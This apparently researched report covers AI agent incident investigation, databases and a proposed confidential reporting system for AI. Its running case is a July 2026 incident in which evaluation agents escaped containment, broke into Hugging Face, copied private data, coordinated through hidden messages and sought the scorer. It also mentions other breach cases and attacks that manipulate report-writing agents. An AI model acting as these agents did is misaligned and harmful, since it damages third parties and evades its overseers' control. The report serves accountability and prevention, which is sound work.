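The OECD and EU templates mostly cover the event, while the experts' list covers the agent, so an investigator needs both kinds of information. None of the three has a field for the strength of the evidence, disagreements between organizations or redactions.

The experts' list is best read as an informed checklist. Two editors compared agents with other AI systems and drew on 23 experts, who appear to be the paper's other authors. Each expert contributed within their specialism, and authors did not necessarily endorse every part. The paper does not report how many experts supported each item or test the list on a real incident.

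It also presents disagreements as open questions rather than attributing positions to particular experts. The main question is how much to record. Reproducing an incident or proving a case in court requires detailed logs, but privacy law and the need to protect trade secrets are reasons to keep less. Other questions are which fields should be mandatory, how long before and after an incident to keep logs, and when an ordinary security report would be enough.

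The paper is more definite about format. It recommends that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough to protect privacy. That would suit a large database but be a mistake in an investigation report. No standard category would have captured agents leaving messages in folder names, or on-call staff advising that an evaluation could continue. Investigators should write a narrative as well as fill in the categories.

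### A template for agent incidents

The template below combines the ordinary fields with those needed for agents. The entries for July 2026 are brief, and the grades use the evidence scale described earlier. A blank cell means investigators still have to establish the answer, while "withheld" means someone has the information but has not published it.

| Field | July 2026 | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
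| Organizations and roles | OpenAI: developer and operator. JFrog: supplier. Hugging Face, a Modal customer and other account holders: affected. | Strong |
| Dates (UTC) | Agents first ran commands at Hugging Face on 11 July at 16:07 and lost access on 13 July. The companies made the link on 20 July. | Strong for 13 July, limited for 16:07 |
| Harm | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset server workers and copied four private code repositories and some private data | Limited |
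| Financial cost | | |
| Models | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents involved) and GPT-5.6 Sol | Good |
| Exact versions and settings | | |
| Instructions | Solve each task using only the intended flaw. Exact text withheld. | Good |
| What the agents were told about their environment | | |
| Permissions | Access to the package server but not directly to the internet | Limited |
| Full list of tools, with versions | | |
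| Number of copies | Tens of thousands launched, about 1,200 on the main message board, about 700 in the attack | Good |
| Links among agents | Messages in folder names on the package server, and shared outside accounts | Good |
| Human decisions | On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. | Statement only |
| Reasons for the advice of 27 June | | |
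| Contributing causes | Impossible tasks, training that sometimes rewarded workarounds, messages from other agents | Limited |
| Disputed points | When agents took over their outside base on 9 July | Limited for the exact time |
| Redactions | Name of the storage service, some training details, most of the reasoning METR wanted to quote | Not graded |
| Corrective actions | Wider monitoring of agents' reasoning, tighter network limits, faster shutdown of evaluations | Statement only |
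| People responsible and due dates | | |

The next investigator can use the blanks as a list of questions. Someone at OpenAI with the right records could answer several of them in a few minutes.

The full report should describe each human decision in more detail than a short entry allows. It should give the person's role, what they knew at the time, and whether they had the authority to act, but it doesn't need to name them. A reader can then tell whether the problem was poor information, an unclear rule or bad judgment.

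Like Okta's, OpenAI's plan of action gives no due dates and does not say who is responsible for each change. Under the heading "Changes made", it lists some tools that are still in development alongside finished work. A better list would separate planned, finished and tested changes.

OpenAI claims in its report that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders could test this fairly easily by running the monitor on the saved transcripts and checking when it first raises an alarm. They should also run it on ordinary transcripts, because a monitor that flags everything would pass the first test too.

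### When to publish

The schedule below starts when an organization has good evidence that an agent caused the incident. In the July case, this happened on 20 July, when the two companies matched their evidence. An affected organization that does not know whose agent was responsible can still publish its own notice, as Hugging Face did.

| Stage | Deadline | July 2026 case | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
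| Direct notice | 24 hours | 21 July | What affected organizations need to protect themselves |
| Public notice | 3 days | 23 July | What happened, who was involved and what is unknown |
| Interim report | 30 days | 19 August | Chronology, provisional scope, urgent recommendations |
| Final report | 6 months | 20 January 2027 | Causes, graded findings, dissents, recommendations |
| Replies to recommendations | 90 days after the final report | 20 April 2027 | What each recipient will do, who is responsible and by when |
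| Follow-up | Each anniversary of the final report | From 20 January 2028 | Which changes are finished, tested or abandoned |

Legal deadlines still apply where they are shorter.

Organizations can realistically publish a notice within three days of containing an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after cutting off the agents, and Okta published its notice three days after disabling the intruder's account. OpenAI's notice followed one day after it and Hugging Face made the link. A notice this early should avoid stating motives, which Hugging Face and OpenAI both got wrong in July.

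A 30-day target for the interim report matches the one used in aviation. Hugging Face's timeline met that target, and OpenAI's full report missed it by a week. Okta published its root cause report 17 days after disabling the account, but still left out most of the people affected. A 30-day target would give investigators about two more weeks than Okta took, so they could repeat their search using a different method, which Okta did only after publication.

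The six-month target is half the aviation target because models change quickly. It still leaves time for repeat-run experiments, comments on the draft, and an outside review of about eight weeks, like the one Anthropic agreed with METR. If the scope changes before the final report is ready, the investigators should publish the change at once.

The 90-day limit for replying to recommendations also comes from aviation. But in a reply, an organization only promises to act, so an annual update is needed to show which recommendations have stalled.

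### Combining separate reports

Several organizations may still publish their own accounts, and a lead investigator should not try to stop them. The reports will be much easier to compare if the organizations all contribute to one chronology. Each entry needs the original time, the corrected UTC time, the organization that recorded the event and an evidence grade. Organizations can add conflicting entries but cannot delete one another's.

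A shared chronology can settle conflicts between organizations' accounts. In the July case, OpenAI and Hugging Face give times hours apart for the takeover of the agents' outside base on 9 July. OpenAI's own table shows that instructions for breaking into the base were on the agents' message board by 03:32, which makes Hugging Face's time of 04:01, the earlier of the two, plausible.

A chronology also has to start early enough to include events that may be related. OpenAI's narrative begins on 8 May, but its table shows that agents first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April. The file may be unrelated to the later message board, but it still belongs in the chronology, with a note that nobody has established a connection.

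An organization that disagrees with a finding should sign a dissent that identifies the exact finding, cites the records that support the objection, and states what evidence would settle the question. If the lead investigator concluded that restarting the evaluations on 7 July contributed to the break-in, and OpenAI disagreed, a useful dissent would explain what OpenAI had checked before the restart. A general statement about its commitment to safety would not help. Members of the investigating team should also be able to dissent.

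Corrections should appear in a dated list at the top of the report, with the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change and any findings it affects. The earlier version should remain available. 1Password did this well on a small scale by leaving its mistaken malware theory in its report and adding a dated note when Okta confirmed the breach. Readers can see what the company had believed and why it changed its mind.

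Corrections also have to reach organizations that relied on the original report. Two days after Okta widened the scope, BeyondTrust added a note to its own account of the incident saying it had checked the new information and found no further exposure. The lead investigator should send each correction to every organization that contributed to the report or received a notice.

### What to withhold

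Reports should leave out passwords, personal data, some training methods, the names of uninvolved people and the details of unpatched software flaws. Other trade secrets can stay private if no finding depends on them. A consistent label lets readers follow an organization's part in the events without knowing its name. OpenAI, for example, calls the storage service "Organization 1", although it does not explain why it withheld the name.

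Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company mainly to force it to disclose secrets in the report that follows. They also note that an attacker could exploit an agent that helps write the report, for example to make it reveal confidential information. A person should therefore compare any AI-written draft with the list of withheld material before publication.

Disclosing too much can also discourage reporting. The paper cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing trade secrets contributed to under-reporting. It contrasts this with the EU's system for reporting aviation occurrences, which removes identifying details and does not punish people for reporting.

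Each redaction needs a short note stating what kind of information was removed, who asked for the removal, whether any finding depends on that information, and when the investigators will review the decision. In the freight example, the note could read, "We removed the warehouse's network addresses at its request. No finding depends on them. We will review this in six months." If a finding does depend on withheld evidence, an outsider who has seen the evidence should confirm that it supports the finding.

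Sometimes investigators can show the full report only to a limited group. Okta first investigated its breach without an incident response firm, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and later hired one, Stroz Friedberg. Okta said in its closing notice that the firm found no evidence of further malicious activity and that the full report is available to customers and partners. Everyone else can't check that conclusion. Besides stating who can read the full report, a joint investigation should publish its methods, the records it searched and the grade of each finding, even if it keeps the logs confidential.

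## What AI incident databases record and miss

An incident report does little to prevent the next incident if only a limited group can read it or nobody can find it. Several public databases collect AI incidents so that others can learn from them. They rely mostly on news stories, so they record what journalists knew, often in the first few days, and much less of what investigators found later.

### How the main collections work

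McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because AI companies had no shared record of their failures like the one in aviation (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Human editors collect news stories and company statements, some submitted by the public, and group all reports of one event into a single record. Because AI has no settled definition, the editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that they keep extending.

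The OECD's monitor is automated. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event, and AI models label each group an incident, a hazard or unrelated, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The models also label the individual articles, and if these labels disagree with the group's, the monitor uses the majority label. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles. A final check compares the new entry with similar ones and should merge duplicates.

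According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a set of AI models run by the company Arcola AI to sort incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. It collects no incidents of its own. AIAAIC is an independent collection that also covers algorithms, automation and public controversies, according to Longterm Wiki's *AIAAIC Repository*.

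| Collection | Source of entries | What it counts | Who classifies | Size in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News, company statements, public submissions | Incidents, each with its reports attached | Human editors | Record numbers had reached at least 1,633 by September |
| OECD monitor | News | Groups of articles about an incident or hazard | AI models | About 17,991 on 1 October |
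| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | The same incidents | AI models | Follows the AI Incident Database |
| AIAAIC | Mostly public reports | Incidents and controversies | Editors and volunteers | Not comparable, because of its wider scope |

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has about 11 times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but this is weak evidence about which is more complete, because much of the gap comes from what each counts as an entry. The OECD monitor listed about 16,358 entries on 14 July and gained 1,633 in the next 79 days, which happens to equal the AI Incident Database's total since it began.

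### How they recorded the July incidents

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the whole Hugging Face intrusion in one record. By 24 November it had 12 reports and six editor's notes attached, with most of the notes tied to a date. The notes include details that emerged well after the first disclosures. For example, the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack and tried to use another AI model to get past a test meant to block bots.

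The record's list of harmed organizations also leaves out the Modal customer whose application the agents took over, although one of the attached articles is about that takeover. The 12 reports include neither METR's investigation nor Hugging Face's technical timeline. The description still follows the companies' first account, in which the models obtained the test's solutions, and omits METR's finding that most agents were seeking the scorer.

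The OECD monitor has at least ten entries that name Hugging Face, dated from 20 July to 29 September. There are so many partly because the monitor, according to its published method, adds articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. But two of the entries are dated 28 July, so the check for duplicates must have failed as well.

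The ten entries give a small test of how consistently AI models classify one event. Nine call it an incident and one calls it a hazard. They all list economic and reputational harm, and one adds harm to human rights. They agree least on the AI system's task, for which the models gave four different answers:

- goal-driven organization only (four entries)
- goal-driven organization and planning (three)
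- planning only (one)
- "other" (two)

Some entries also have the facts wrong. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the break-in to 22 July, six days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. An entry from the day before, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), correctly gives the dates as 11 to 13 July. The entry that calls the case a hazard, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), contradicts itself. Its summary describes breaches at Hugging Face and Modal but also states that no agents left OpenAI's network, and according to the explanation of its label, no direct harm had occurred.

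The next table checks the Hugging Face case against the main fields of the template for agent incidents.

| Field | AI Incident Database (one record) | OECD monitor (ten entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations and roles | Developer, operator and harmed parties, but not JFrog or the Modal customer | Affected group given only as "business"; company names appear in the text |
| Date of the incident | 11 July, with the reason for choosing it | Right in one summary, wrong in another, vague or missing in the rest |
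| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified pre-release model | Two entries name GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Severity | No field | Filled in twice, with only the words "AI incident" |
| Autonomy | No field | Filled in once |
| Instructions, permissions, transcripts | No field | No field |
| Causes | A clause about the flaw in the package server | No field |
| Remedies | Links to the companies' statements | No field |
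| Corrections | Dated notes and an edit history | No field |

AISI's case shows why it helps to record who developed a model separately from who ran it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as the developers and AISI as the organization running the agents. It also links to AISI's full technical report, though it gives a start date of 26 July, a day later than AISI's. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) instead attributes the AI to a "British government lab", so someone searching the OECD's entries for Anthropic's models would miss it.

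The monitor can also merge separate events into one entry. OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) combines AISI's case with a case at Meta that has its own record in the AI Incident Database. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki posts with the Hugging Face intrusion.

OECD has at least two entries on Anthropic's incidents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, dated 30 July, lists harm to human rights and reputation. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, dated 1 September, lists economic and reputational harm, and gives the models' task as detecting anomalies, which is close to the opposite of what they did. Neither mentions the fourth incident, which Anthropic's staff found in August. A third entry,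 *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, covers OpenAI and Anthropic together. Its summary describes break-ins, but it is labeled a "hazard" because the model that assigned the label found no realized harm in the source article.

These are a few high-profile cases, so the error rate across all 17,991 entries could be quite different. Heavy press coverage probably makes duplicates more likely, and most entries received far less coverage. Still, a researcher who counted the OECD's entries on agents breaking into other companies' systems in July would get a number several times too high.

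### What is missing

Near misses rarely make the news, because a story needs an event that journalists can find out about. In the freight example, a near miss would have left only a failed login. The OECD monitor collects hazards, a category that should include near misses, but most of the hazards it lists are warnings and forecasts. Nine of the first 16 entries on its list on 1 October were hazards. They included a forecast of job losses by 2035, the risk warnings in Anthropic's share prospectus, and a bank's view that a Meta shopping agent could hurt Apple's revenue. Only one resembled a near miss. It was a facial recognition trial at London stations that produced a false match but no arrests.

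AI incident databases record few events that happen inside companies. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed only 2% of reported incidents as happening before a system's release. The agent incidents of 2026 mostly happened in testing, and the public learned of many of them only because the companies disclosed them. METR's list includes cases from its own evaluations, which a database of news stories would probably miss.

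In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023 in the AI Incident Database. An editor told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the press names Meta but not the tool that made the fake video. Similarly, in Transluce's cases, investigators could see what the agents did but often couldn't tell whose they were.

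The records that explain an agent's behaviour are even harder to get. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting based on public data leaves out the chain of thought and browsing history, which are useful but may be sensitive. Companies also usually keep exact model versions and settings to themselves. Without these records, an editor can seldom confirm a cause. *Incident 1604* describes the flaw in the package server, but not the impossible tasks or the training that may have encouraged workarounds. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity, the extent of harm and technical details is unavoidable.

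Missing corrections are easier to fix, since someone only needs to go back and update the entry. The OECD's system writes each summary when it adds the entry. The OECD's first entry on the Hugging Face breach, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), came out the day before OpenAI admitted its role. It does not name OpenAI, so a reader who finds only that entry would not learn whose agents were responsible.

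Neither database records much about remedies, although other developers would probably find that information the most useful. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) had to look for remedies in 9,705 news articles. News articles can show what fix a company announced, but seldom whether it worked.

Finally, none of these collections records exposure, meaning how much people used the systems in which something went wrong, so their counts alone can't give incident rates. The AI Incident Database added at least six incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis between May and July, but without the miles driven, nobody can tell whether six is a lot. Exposure is even harder to define for agents, because an hour of summarizing documents carries less risk than an hour of hacking practice. A developer could at least publish the number of runs of each kind, as AISI did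 for its test.

### Why the counts rise

Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October, according to Booth. The OECD's count rose by almost half between April and October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). AI may well be causing more harm, since far more people use it, but these figures are weak evidence of how much more.

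A news-based monitor can add more entries simply because the press is covering AI more. Suppose there are 1,000 AI news events in a day and 2% concern incidents, producing 20 entries. If AI news doubles and the share falls to 1.5%, the monitor adds 30 entries, or 50% more, even though incidents make up a smaller part of the news. The OECD reports the same pattern on its front page, noting that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share does not show that AI is getting safer either, because more stories about new products or stock prices would also lower it.

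Editors' choices also affect what a database records. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 records between May and July. At least 15 concern Kosovo, compared with 11 in the whole category for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The Kosovo count is high because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some of the 148 incidents happened years earlier, so the counts for past years can change as records are added. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns of this and adds that the true numbers are probably higher.

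The OECD's total did not grow faster when the agent incidents came to light. A copy of the OECD page shows about 14,783 entries on 10 May, so the total grew by about 24 a day until mid-July and by about 21 a day from then until October. A year of alarming disclosures about agents made little difference to a total that includes thousands of stories about deepfakes, fraud and lawsuits.

The databases are still useful. They are free and open to anyone, and they preserve cases that would otherwise be hard to find, such as those from Kosovo. The AI Incident Database publishes charts of how long incidents take to reach the press and which outlets report them, so readers can judge some of its biases. The OECD monitor covers far more countries than a small team of editors could, and it gives the reason for every label, which makes its mistakes easy to spot. The Federation of American Scientists,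 a US policy group, thinks such databases probably hold a small fraction of all incidents and are better suited to holding developers publicly accountable. That seems right. A database can show that a kind of failure has happened and who was involved, but engineers need another source to learn how to prevent it.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation has had a shared system for reporting near misses since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

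The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the programme. NASA had the expertise and could not punish anyone. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA receives the reports.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened and gives a name and phone number. At least two analysts with long experience in aviation read each report and can call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the name and other identifying details and returns the part of the form that carried them to the reporter, with a date stamp. If a report describes a hazard that needs quick action, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database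 of reports without names.

The date stamp is valuable because it can protect the reporter from a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
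- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it

The FAA cannot use a report submitted to NASA as evidence for a penalty unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes on accident and crime reports with the names attached.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 reports a year. The AI Incident Database would add about 600 a year at its pace from May to July. Most of the NASA reports describe events that no journalist would have heard of, including many that caused no damage.

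Even 100,000 reports a year cannot show how often something goes wrong, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many people stay silent. If 1,000 crews misread an approach and 10% report it, NASA gets 100 reports. If a newsletter article then raises that share to 20%, the count doubles with no change in safety. Several people may also report the same event, and protection from penalties gives them more reason to report a possible violation than a faulty instrument. In aviation, the total number of flights is at least known. In an AI incident reporting system, both the share of events reported and the total amount of use would be unknown, so the reports would be useful for discovering kinds of failure but not for comparing companies.

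### A confidential system for AI

An engineer who sees an agent try a stranger's password and fail has little reason to tell anyone outside the company. A confidential system could accept a short report covering the task, the model version, the tools, what the agent tried and what stopped it. The engineer could attach the relevant part of the transcript for reviewers to read and then delete. If three companies reported agents trying passwords they had found in old emails, the reviewers could warn every operator without naming those companies.

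Staff would need to be free to report without their employer's permission, as pilots are. Two OpenAI employees warned senior executives about security months before the July intrusion, without effect, according to a *New York Times* article in the AI Incident Database's record. A confidential channel would have given them somewhere else to send the warning, although the law would have to override any confidentiality agreement they had signed.

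Making reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a mention of an unreleased research model might identify one of them. Reviewers could delay publication, combine similar reports and describe the failure without the setting. Some reports would lose so much detail that only the alert would be worth publishing.

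Who runs the reporting system matters as much as its rules. A regulator would face the FAA's original problem, which was that people are reluctant to report to an agency that can punish them. The Frontier Model Forum already has a channel for sharing, but its members are the companies that many reports would be about, and smaller operators cannot use it. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, but describes it as open, not confidential. The best choice is probably a university or nonprofit research group with government funding set by law and no power to punish. It would need reviewers who understand AI agents, and it could not take money from AI developers without losing some trust.

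Several groups have proposed parts of such a system. The Future Society wants a US national database with compulsory reports of the most serious events and voluntary reports of near misses, according to Bloomberg Government. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the House in June 2026, would define the main terms and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments already know how to collect data on software flaws and companies object less. Beginning there would cover agents that break into systems, but not the freight company's agent that deleted bookings it had misidentified as duplicates.

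Legal protection is the most difficult part. McGregor argues that a company that writes down its AI's harms may be creating evidence for people who sue it, and points to a jury's March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction as a sign of where the law is heading. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited regulation, told Bloomberg Government that reporting could invite lawsuits and that sweeping requirements could yield a lot of useless information. The Future Society's Caroline Jeanmarie replied that taking part could help a company in court by giving it evidence that it had acted with care. Both effects are plausible, but a company's lawyers will probably give more weight to the risk of lawsuits. A law could keep the report itself out of court, as CIRCIA does for cyber incidents.

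Copying the aviation rules exactly would not work. They exclude crimes, and an agent that enters another company's system may have done something that would be a crime if a person did it. Excluding every such event would lose many of the most useful reports. A better rule would exclude cases in which a person intended the harm, or knew about it and let it continue. The five-year condition makes sense for one pilot, but a company running millions of agent tasks could use up its protection in a week. The protection should therefore go to the employee who reports, with a narrower version for the company.

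A company could try to game even these rules by reporting many trivial cases and advertising its openness, or by reporting an embarrassing incident just before a journalist publishes it. Companies should therefore get no credit for the number of reports they file, and they should still warn affected organizations and meet any legal duty to notify an authority. Reviewers should also be free to ignore reports that contain nothing new.

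The objection about public accountability is stronger. If OpenAI had been able to report its agents' use of the German wiki in confidence, it might have felt even less pressure to tell the public. A confidential system should therefore handle near misses and minor events, while serious incidents should still lead to a public report that names the company. Outsiders would also need to remain free to publish what they find. The researchers who rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages did not need OpenAI's consent, and their findings belong in a public database, under one entry that someone keeps up to date.
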